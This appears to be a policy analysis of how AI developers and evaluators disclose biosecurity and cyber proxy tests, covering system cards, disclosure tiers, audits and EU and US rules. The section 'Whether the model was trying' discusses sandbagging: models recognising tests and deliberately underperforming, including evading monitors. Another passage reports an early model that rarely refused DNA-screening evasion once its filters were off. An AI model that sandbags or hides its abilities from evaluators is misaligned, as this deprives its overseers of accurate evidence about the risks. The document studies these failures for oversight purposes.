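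The company names its two private biology tests, which outside experts helped build, and gives their sizes, formats and scores. One of them, the Meta BioProtocol Proxy, has 400 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, with tasks such as identifying a missing step. The questions are based on 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones.

STREAM's three threat-relevance criteria cover the threat and the test's suitability, the meaning of the scores, and an example question. Meta meets the minimum for the first criterion and most of the requirements for full credit. It describes two outcomes it wants to prevent: people with low or moderate skill obtaining medium-impact chemical or biological weapons, and highly skilled people obtaining high-impact biological ones. It also explains how the experts chose the procedures and the substitute organisms, and lists several limits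 of its tests. However, Meta uses the same set of tests for both groups of attackers. A skilled team may already know everything that a beginner would learn from a model with a high score, so readers also need to know which tests matter for which group.

Meta's report is weaker on what the scores mean. The model scored 43.6% on the protocol test, while the three comparison models scored between 46.0% and 51.0%. Meta infers that releasing the model would add little risk, but doesn't say what score would be strong evidence that a model can or cannot help an attacker. Readers can work out that a score far above those of the other models would have been a problem, but not how far above. A strict grader would give no credit for this, because the criterion requires an explanation of what the test can show about a capability, and Meta only compares one model with others.

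This choice of rule changes the conclusion. On three SecureBio tests, Meta's model scored about the same as human experts, and gpt-oss-120b, a comparison model, scored much higher.

| Test | Human experts | Meta's model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48.1% |

A rule that allowed the release of only those models clearly below expert level would have blocked Meta's model. Meta's rule allowed it because attackers could already download a better one. That is a reasonable argument about the effect of one more release. But the rule lets the least cautious developer set the standard, because whenever someone releases a stronger open model, everyone else can release models up to that level.

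STREAM's example-question criterion requires an actual question and answer, so a description of the question types does not earn credit. Meta's description tells readers that the test measures following and correcting procedures rather than recalling facts about weapons, but they would need to see a question to judge how difficult the test is.

Meta also gives results for two formats of its other private test, the BioKnowledge Proxy. On questions with one correct answer, Meta's model scored 69.5% and gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5%. On questions with several correct answers, they scored 28.7% and 42.2%. The gap was nearly twice as large on the harder format, much as it was for o1 and o3 on the virology test, though the margins of error are wide. Because Meta reports both formats, readers don't have to base their conclusions on only one.

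Full disclosure of test conditions lets outsiders find weaknesses that are not visible in the headline scores. Meta disclosed that it did not test what its model could do after someone retrained it for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But anyone can download the model, so a capable group could retrain it this way. The assumption is especially hard to reconcile with a threat model that includes highly skilled attackers, even if their skill is in biology. Meta says it intends to test retraining.

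Meta's cyber results have similar limits. The model compromised none of ten practice machines, even though Meta gave it the answer to each step it failed so that it could attempt the next. It solved one of 12 private challenges that involved exploiting software flaws. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which suits a threat model in which attackers can keep trying, but it gave the model only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta acknowledges that the tools may have led it to underestimate the model, and that its tests left out the defences a real company would have.

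### The GPT-6.2 system card

By 2026, OpenAI no longer argued that its leading models were below the High threshold for biology. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and treated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, as High for biological and chemical risks. This removes the main problem Stein-Perlman found in the o3 report, since OpenAI doesn't have to explain why a model that beats experts is still below High. The question for its biology tests is now whether the model has reached the next level, Critical.

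*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several new proxy tests. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not simply have read them. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI calls it a useful proxy for scientific creativity, which it says could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. Because OpenAI states this assumption, readers can question it.

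A third proxy, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory.

OpenAI's description of this test includes much of the information required by the threat-relevance criteria. The capability is clear, and the simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility. Readers can therefore infer that the result is more relevant to a well-funded group than to a novice at home, which is enough to meet the minimum. For full credit, a developer would have to state this connection and explain why performance in a simulation is a suitable measure of work in a real laboratory, where equipment can fail in ways the simulation does not include.

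OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. This disclosure meets at least the minimum, because it tells readers that no score would currently count as strong evidence either way. It is also more honest than choosing a number after seeing the result. But no score, however low, can support a claim that the model is below Critical until OpenAI decides what score would be worrying.

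The task description also gives readers some of the information an example would. It shows that the task involves a long chain of decisions and that nobody helped the model once it had started. A short extract from the model's work, with the assessors' comments, would show how good the work has to be to earn a high score.

OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to test whether the model could think of new biological threats. They questioned a version without safeguards in a secure setting, and OpenAI published only their overall verdict that the model was weak at this. Withholding the details seems right, given the subject, but readers have to rely on the judgement of two people and cannot tell how much the result depended on how they questioned the model.

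### Outside testers and conflicting results

Readers of the GPT-6.2 system card can compare OpenAI's results with those of outside testers, and the results do not all agree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found a slight decline on tests for the High level and a small improvement on tests for the Critical level. Sequitur found large improvements. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes both gains and losses.

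These results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. SecureBio's knowledge tests consist of difficult biology questions, while Sequitur's simulation requires the model to run a project. A model could easily improve at long projects without gaining more knowledge of biology. Anyone who read only that "outside experts found no step change in biology", or only Sequitur's result, would miss this distinction.

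SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. A test's format should be reported with its score, because readers need both to compare results. SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6% indicates that it used the harder format, in which o3 scored 44%, so the improvement since o3 is about 17 points. A reader who instead compared SecureBio's figure with the 59% that OpenAI's 2025 report gave for o3 might think that models had hardly improved at virology in 19 months.

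SecureBio also says its scores leave out questions the model refused, so they do not show how much help an ordinary customer could get.

The results of refusal tests can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio tested whether an agent could evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. All the versions with full safeguards refused every request. With the separate filters for biological content switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

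If OpenAI had published only the result with full safeguards, readers would have seen 100% and learned nothing about the fault. Nearly all the protection would have come from the filters, and anyone who got past them, or had permission to use the model without them, would have met almost no resistance. The capability remained high throughout. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

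SecureBio also gives a useful timeline. It received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers therefore had enough time to find a serious fault and see it corrected, but OpenAI had only four days to consider the final report before the release. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, after customers had been using the model for two weeks.

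External cyber tests also gave different impressions. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models, according to Mowshowitz, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both could be true if GPT-6 Astra was already at the frontier. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three kinds of test that Irregular used on the earlier model: narrow tasks, complete multi-stage attacks, and attacks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The last kind avoids one of the main weaknesses of simulated targets. A claim that a model did or didn't improve on "cyber tests" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the testers used.

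### Whether the model was trying

Mowshowitz offers another explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's unimpressive biology scores. He suspects the model recognised the tests and did worse than it could have, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had also found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without them noticing.

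This evidence shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that it happened. A model that can hide its ability when researchers push it to may not do so otherwise, and differences between the tests could explain the pattern of scores just as well. Mowshowitz himself presents sandbagging only as the explanation that best fits the data.

A low score is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of models' ability to act covertly are weak because models probably recognise them, may hold back on purpose, and may not have been prompted or trained well enough to show their full ability. The author also thinks system cards and risk reports overstate the reliability of alignment assessments. A developer that cites a low biology score to argue that a model is below Critical should disclose how often the model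 appeared to recognise that test, and whether scores differed when it did. If the developer says only that the model has become more aware of tests overall, readers know to be careful but can't tell which scores to distrust.

### What readers know about the evaluators

A reader who cannot inspect a test may decide to trust the people who ran it, but developers often disclose little about them. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. In its account of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio discloses much more about access. It lists the kinds of model version it tested, says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's abilities, and states that it kept control of its own methods.

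Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also moved away from simply claiming that a biological capability is absent. Google DeepMind took precautions once Gemini 3 Pro reached its alert threshold. Anthropic issued a separate risk report in February 2026 and let SecureBio examine the unredacted section on chemical and biological risks. SecureBio called its review the first of its kind, according to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*.

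A reviewer who sees the hidden evidence can tell the public whether it supports the published conclusion. This works best if the developer has said in advance which results would have led to a different conclusion. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify those results, so a reviewer could check the tests and the reasoning but would have no fixed threshold for judging the results.

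## What should be withheld, and who should see it

Developers and evaluators have four reasons to keep parts of a proxy test secret. Some details are information hazards, published questions can end up in later models' training data, a developer can train its model towards a test it knows, and some methods are trade secrets. A developer that withholds details because they are "sensitive" may mean any of these, but none of them applies to the whole test.

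### What each reason covers

| Part of the proxy | Information hazard | Contamination | Training towards the test | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | If hazardous | Yes | Yes | If costly to write |
| Answers | If hazardous | Yes | Yes | If costly to write |
| Threat model | Details only | No | No | No |
| Method | Ways to unlock dangerous abilities | No | Grading rules | Elicitation techniques |
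| Scores | Rarely | No | Scores on single questions | No |

The answers are usually the most hazardous part to disclose, since a correct answer to a hazardous question is what an attacker lacks. A complete threat model can also be hazardous because it describes a workable route and the obstacles along it. But nobody could make a weapon from a general outline of the threat, the number of questions or the novices' average score. The model's overall score is rarely hazardous either, unless it shows that a model anyone can download is unusually good at a particular dangerous step.

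Contamination is a reason to withhold a test's questions and answers, but only while evaluators still use the test. If a model has trained on leaked questions, its score rises and it looks more dangerous than it is. That is the safer error for a developer trying to rule out a danger, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable.

Deliberate training can instead lower the score. A developer generally wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and could get one by training its model to refuse or forget those particular questions while leaving closely related knowledge intact. Scores on individual questions would show the developer which ones to target. SecureBio therefore gives developers only summary scores, according to its published principles for assessing models. This reason applies mainly to tests that outsiders own, because a developer that wrote its own test already knows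 the questions.

Trade secrets include the prompts, tools and training methods that make a company's models perform well. They also include evaluators' question sets, since good ones are expensive to write. But a competitor gains almost nothing from learning which score a company finds reassuring, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to leave out a threshold.

The four reasons for withholding information also apply to different audiences, so no single ranking of audiences from least to most trusted can fit all four. Hazardous details should be kept from the general public, but a developer may need them to build safeguards. If the worry is that a developer will train its model towards a test, the developer should not see the questions. Trade secrets must be kept from competitors.

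### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* uses such a ranking. The issue brief is based on expert discussions and gives the preliminary views of the Forum's member companies.

1. **Public.** Everyone gets the research question, the field of biology, the general method, a profile of any participants, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Reports on question sets should include one example, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. If the test itself is public, so are its full method and results.
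2. **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors also get the complete threat model, the detailed methods, the elicitation techniques and a detailed interpretation of the results.
3. **Private.** Specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that improved its biology scores, and private question sets go only to those who need them, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency.

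Information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. Test results can also change who gets access. If a test exposes a weakness that people could exploit, the developer would keep that information private until it had fixed the weakness, or for a set period such as 12 months.

Some of these placements are open to question. The Forum would keep the methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, but Hong and colleagues published a detailed account of their laboratory trial, which used a harmless virus. Without that account, outsiders would know much less about how weakly scores on written tests predict performance in practical work.

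Elicitation is in the second tier only because the experts disagreed. Many wanted developers to publish their techniques, and the Forum suggests a compromise in which developers disclose the hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Scores from before and after elicitation would be more informative than hours, which don't show whether the effort succeeded. Publishing these scores would not reveal any techniques.

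### Whether to publish the interpretation

The most disputed question is who should see the detailed interpretation of proxy tests. The Forum wants developers to share it "among trusted networks only", although they may publish some of it at a high level.

There is a good case for tiered disclosure. Suppose a developer explains that its model gives expert advice on one step towards a weapon, that most groups who try fail at this step, and that the other steps are easier. Even if every test question were harmless, an attacker would learn from the explanation where to use the model and where to pay for other help. A developer can publish a cautious summary now and add to it later, but it cannot take back a detailed account. It may also write more frankly for a few experts than for everyone, and those experts can still correct its mistakes. The public still gets more than a number, because the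 first tier includes the study's limitations and an overall risk level, such as medium, high or critical.

But readers cannot check a risk level without the reasoning behind it. As in the earlier example using Bayes' rule, they cannot interpret a score without some idea of how often dangerous and harmless models pass. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's o3 report did not explain its conclusion. Under the Forum's tiers, OpenAI could have explained it to a few organisations, including its competitors, and the public would still have been unable to interpret the score. The Forum's members are also the companies whose claims the public would be checking, so they have an interest in keeping this material private even if their concern about hazards is sincere.

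Much of the disagreement disappears if developers divide the interpretation in two. The first part covers which test scores would be reassuring or worrying and why, what the test leaves out, and whether anyone has compared it with a more realistic task. The second covers which steps on the route to a weapon are hardest and which of those the model makes easier. A statement from the first part, such as "Below 40% is reassuring because novices average 40%", is no use to an attacker. STREAM, whose criteria experts had checked for sensitivity, asks developers to publish this kind of statement.

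The two parts cannot always be separated. If a proxy is weak because it misses a little-known route, a full account of the weakness would reveal that route. The developer could still say that the test leaves something out, and that a low score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, without saying what is missing. Someone outside the company who knows what is missing would then have to confirm that this description is fair.

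### When a developer claims inability

The Forum reports that some experts think developers should be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These experts argue that disclosure is less risky in this case, because the evaluators have already checked that the capability is absent, and that outsiders need more detail to review such a claim. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall risk level.

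The need for review is the better argument for disclosure, since outsiders may spot a flaw in the proxy or the elicitation. The argument about risk is partly circular because it assumes the model lacks the capability, which is what outsiders are supposed to check. It also applies only to details about the model. A hazardous question remains hazardous after a weak model fails it, because somebody could later put it to a stronger one.

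Applied consistently, this view would require openness even about models that have crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as High rather than Critical for biological risk, which implies that the model lacks the abilities that define the Critical level, and the public needs evidence for that claim too.

### Canada's default of openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute starts from the opposite position in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post on the website of ISED, Canada's industry department. It wants evaluators to publish as much as they can and to decide deliberately what to hold back. It lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with safety-critical contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test sets that could contaminate later models. The list does not include the threat model or the interpretation of results.

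When evaluators cannot release a hazardous dataset, ISED asks them to describe how they made and validated it and to provide other details about the data, possibly including some synthetic examples. For a secret set of troubleshooting questions, they might say who wrote it, how many specialists checked each answer, how many questions they discarded, and how novices and experts scored. Readers would learn much of what they might have looked for in the questions.

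ISED does not specify what "validated" means, which could be anything from proofreading the answers to comparing scores with laboratory performance. Elsewhere in the post, it says readers must be able to judge construct and external validity, which would need something closer to a laboratory comparison.

The post covers AI evaluations in general. Under its broad exception for misuse, evaluators should withhold from the public any feature of the metrics, procedure or test set that could help a malicious user. A cautious developer could use this exception to withhold a great deal. The Forum and ISED would often recommend the same public report, but when nobody is sure whether a detail is hazardous, the Forum would withhold it and ISED would lean towards publishing it.

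According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the international network of governments to which Canada belongs still considers it an open question what evaluators should share. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has set up a working group on biology evaluations that will use only public information and general discussion. One of the group's aims is to make results comparable, so its work should give some idea of how much experts can achieve without secret material.

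### Attestations and example questions

STREAM does not penalise a developer for leaving sensitive information out of a model report if an independent party, such as a government institute, has received that specific information and provides an attestation for the report. This applies to any detail the developer reasonably believes it should not publish, including details that McCaslin and colleagues had not thought of.

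The strength of an attestation depends on its wording. "We have seen the questions" means little more than that the questions exist. "We re-marked a sample of the answers and agree with the threshold" is much stronger. In both cases, the public has to trust that the independent party was competent and that the developer showed it everything relevant.

Checking a developer's test is also different from running another one. A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments (2025) lists confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods as separate benefits. An attestation usually provides only the first, so it could confirm that a developer ran a proxy test as described even if the proxy was worthless.

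The independent party must also be free to disclose what it finds. METR explains in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. Government institutes may have more authority, but they need checking too. A critique from the Federation of American Scientists objects that a US executive order on classified AI benchmarking makes one body both set the standards and verify compliance, with no outside expert to catch its errors.

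Example questions let readers judge part of a secret test. A redacted example is a real question with gaps, so it shows the test's difficulty and format but may hide the part that makes the question relevant. A synthetic example is complete but was never in the test. Either way, the public has to trust whoever chose or wrote the example. An independent party could reduce the need for trust by choosing at random which question to redact. For synthetic questions, evaluators could check whether models and people score about the same on them as on the real ones. Li and colleagues did something similar with WMDP's public and withheld questions.

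### Held-out questions

Evaluators can withhold some questions from everyone and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the shared questions. If the model does much better on the shared questions, they have probably leaked. If it does much worse on them, the developer may have trained it to fail or refuse them. SecureBio regularly makes this comparison. Its terms also forbid developers to train on any part of its tests, and it adds canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters that make leaks easier to detect.

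How many test questions to withhold is still under debate. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially. It suggests that impartial outside bodies should keep the withheld data. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, but according to its announcement, the first three tasks involve image analysis rather than dangerous capabilities.

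Held-out questions protect a score from leaks and targeted training, but they don't show that the test measures danger. They may also be less secret than they appear, because outside evaluators normally access a model through its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question they ask. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers need protection from each other, and explores cryptographic and hardware solutions.

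MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter, describes an August 2026 pilot of this idea in which AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini model on prompts that Google could not see. The arrangement hid selected parts of the code and relied on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so each side could keep its secrets. It still depended partly on trusting Google, and the pilot could not verify everything. Even so, the public would have to trust the developer much less than if the developer had simply promised not to look at the prompts.

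### Rules for outside evaluators

SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so they can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. Developers have no authority to remove results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, and consults a published list or people from academia, civil society and government to judge what is hazardous. Whenever it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

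That last statement is especially useful to the public, because readers who know whether the missing pages would change the conclusion can judge how far to rely on the rest. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the rule against concealment has some effect, since the report disclosed how rarely an early version refused dangerous requests without its filters. But OpenAI had already fixed that fault, so publication did it little harm. A serious fault that a developer refused to fix would be a harder test of the rule.

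The public must therefore trust SecureBio to risk its relationship with a developer that may be paying it and can choose not to invite it back. SecureBio discloses any funding and never lets payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but losing access could matter more than losing a fee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could undermine the independence of evaluators working inside the company if it has too much control over access, notes or records. It suggests, among other things, having a neutral party hold the evaluators' notes in escrow in case of a dispute.

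SecureBio's principles build on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio helped to write. The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and version 1 is dated 4 December 2025. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's launch notice for the network, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists staff from METR, RAND and SecureBio among the speakers.

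*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as a set of minimum conditions for access, resources, independence of analysis and openness about methods. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

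An evaluator that meets these conditions can do a proper job, but it could still choose a quiz with little relation to laboratory work, so compliance does not show that the proxy is valid. The public also has to rely on the evaluator's own account of its compliance unless someone else checks it. Adan and colleagues add that the organisations that drafted standards like AEF-1 mostly had the necessary infrastructure already, so the standards may not suit evaluators with fewer resources. If only a few well-funded organisations can comply, the public will have few independent opinions to compare.

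### Four levels of audit

Some researchers think no amount of publication would be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many details about safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, and that companies cannot credibly check their own work. They want outside auditors to examine non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

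They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has taken on the company's word. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable models in general. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

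An audit of a proxy test could help most with the claims that are hardest to check from outside, such as whether a developer ran other tests and left out the worrying results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's, and to consider whether a test measures what it is meant to. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary or redacted version.

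The public would then have to trust the auditor, whose customer is usually the company under audit. Some of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. The paper does propose safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

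The paper shows that publication is not enough, but it is still necessary. If an audit summary gives a conclusion and an assurance level but not the threshold or the test's main limitations, readers cannot check the conclusion. The paper does ask for public reports to explain their reasoning, and developers could do so without revealing any test questions.

### One private test and three audiences

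Suppose an outside evaluator owns a private test of 250 short-answer questions about faults in laboratory work. The evaluator uses 200 regularly and holds back 50, which it runs in a sealed system like the one in the Gemini pilot. The test, the results and all the figures are fictional.

| Part of the proxy | The public | A government institute | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Untrained people with little money, who mostly fail for want of laboratory skill | The full version | What it needs to design safeguards |
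| Questions | The number, format and general subject, with two synthetic examples | All 250 | The 200 regular questions, which pass through its servers |
| Answers | None | The full answer key | None, except dangerous outputs from its model that it needs to block |
| Elicitation | 60 hours of work, with web search, which raised the score from 19% to 28% | Every prompt and setting | Every prompt and setting |
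| Scores | 28% on the regular questions (95% interval 22% to 34%) and 26% on the held-out ones (14% to 38%) | The result for each question | The same as the public |
| Meaning of the scores | The evaluator rules the ability out if the whole interval is below 40%, the average for novices with web search. It fixed this rule in advance. | The same, with detailed reasons for each route | The same as the public |
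| Known gaps | The test leaves out one realistic route, so the score is not evidence about it. Nobody has compared scores with laboratory performance. | Which route, and why it matters | Which route, so that it can add safeguards |

The developer gets some hazardous details that the public doesn't, but learns no more than the public about scores on individual questions. A three-step ladder of access would not allow for this.

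A reader who sees only the public column can apply the 40% rule, question it, or choose a stricter one. The scores on the two sets of questions are close, so they show no sign of a leak or targeted training. But with only 50 held-out questions, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, and a sceptical reader could reasonably ask the evaluator to hold back more questions.

The reader cannot judge the missing route. For that, the institute might publish this attestation:

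"We read all 250 questions and the full threat model, and re-marked 50 of the model's answers. The score supports the claim that the model is poor at troubleshooting, but not any claim about the route that the test leaves out. We have seen the developer's safeguards for that route but have not tested them. Neither the evaluator nor the developer paid us."

This reveals nothing about the route, but readers know that safety on that point depends on untested safeguards rather than the model's low score.

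If the model had scored 70%, the evaluator might reasonably have told the public less about the questions' subject and how much elicitation helped. It could still have published the score and the 40% rule, since an attacker would learn little from them beyond what a public "High" rating had already revealed.

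## What laws and official codes require

Industry proposals for disclosure, such as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, are voluntary. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some disclosure from the largest AI developers, and the US government has a voluntary testing programme. None of the published rules requires a particular proxy test. They differ in whether a developer must name the proxies it used, whether it must justify treating them as valid, who receives the information, and what happens if it is missing.

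| Regime | Must the developer name the proxy? | Must it justify the proxy's validity? | Who receives the information? | What follows if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the regulator | Largely | The regulator gets a full report, and the public sometimes gets a summary | The European Commission can demand it and impose fines |
| California | No | No | The public | Up to $1 million per violation if the report falls short of the law |
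| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | The public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Apparently not | Apparently not | The public, and an auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal framework | Unknown | Unknown | The federal government | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |

### What the EU's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to comply with the Act either way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that signatories who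 follow the Code comply with the Act. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers dangerous capabilities. A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases a model. The report must describe the tests and tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baseline. The developer therefore has to name its proxies to the AI Office, and can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

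The developer must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. This is stricter than STREAM's single example, which the developer chooses, but five samples could still miss a flaw in the test. If 30% of the questions were irrelevant to the threat, as in STREAM's hypothetical case, there would be a 17% chance that none of the irrelevant questions appeared in the samples.

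### Whether the Code requires a valid proxy

Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer might show this with a large sample, repeated runs, and precautions against contamination. Reproducibility means other people could get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. A developer can give those materials to the AI Office securely instead of publishing them.

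External validity is the most important of the three for proxy tests. The Code defines it as making a test's results suitable for use as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Its examples of evidence include documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. But a developer could list every difference between a troubleshooting quiz and a laboratory without knowing whether the quiz predicts performance in the laboratory. Because these are only examples, the AI Office could still ask for better evidence.

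The definition also covers only the model's behaviour, but many biological threat models depend on what people do with its answers. A model might give real users the same good advice it gives in a test, and they might still fail in the laboratory, as most of the novices did in the 2025 trial.

The three requirements do not include construct validity, but other parts of the Code partly make up for this. Developers must use methods appropriate for the risk and justify in detail, in the Model Report, why they consider the risk acceptable. To justify relying on a low score, a developer would probably have to argue that the test measures the right thing.

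The Code also makes some provision for proxies that turn out to be wrong. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If later evidence undermines a test's external validity, and with it the developer's case for safety, the developer must update its Model Report. If a signatory discovered, as in the fictional fermentation example, that low-scoring models still helped novices, it would have to reassess the risk and tell the AI Office.

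The AI Office may not receive details of a developer's tests until after the model is released. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the tests, so the Office may lack the evidence to check that explanation until the full report arrives.

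Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to final report. That may have been enough, because the Code lets the time vary with how new the method is, and SecureBio used at least one established test.

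### What the EU public receives

Signatories to the Code must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include a high-level description of the results, but it could apparently omit the proxy's name, the threshold and any evidence of validity. CSET criticises this part of the Code for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

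Developers don't have to publish even a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The exemption also removes the need for outside evaluators. It could wrongly cover a more capable model if the benchmarks are too insensitive to detect the difference. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied on the easier version of the virology test, so a developer using only that version could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

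The Code has some protection against this mistake. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the developer must allow for measurement error and have no other reason to believe that the risk has increased. But the public may never see the comparison, so the AI Office would have to notice a poorly chosen benchmark. Without enough specialists, it could miss a proxy's flaws even if it received every detail. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

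### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a Model Report didn't explain why a proxy was suitable, the Commission would probably start by asking for the explanation. It could then fine a developer that refused to answer or misled it. The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine.

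The AI Office is also commissioning tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the office, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The office could use these to compare models from different developers on the same test, which it cannot easily do with the developers' own results. The new tests would still be proxies, and the office would need to show that they were valid.

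### GovAI's recommendations

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies the difficulty of comparing results as the first problem. It finds that developers' biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that the current rules give developers considerable discretion over all three. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* similarly finds differences in definitions, baselines and scoring.

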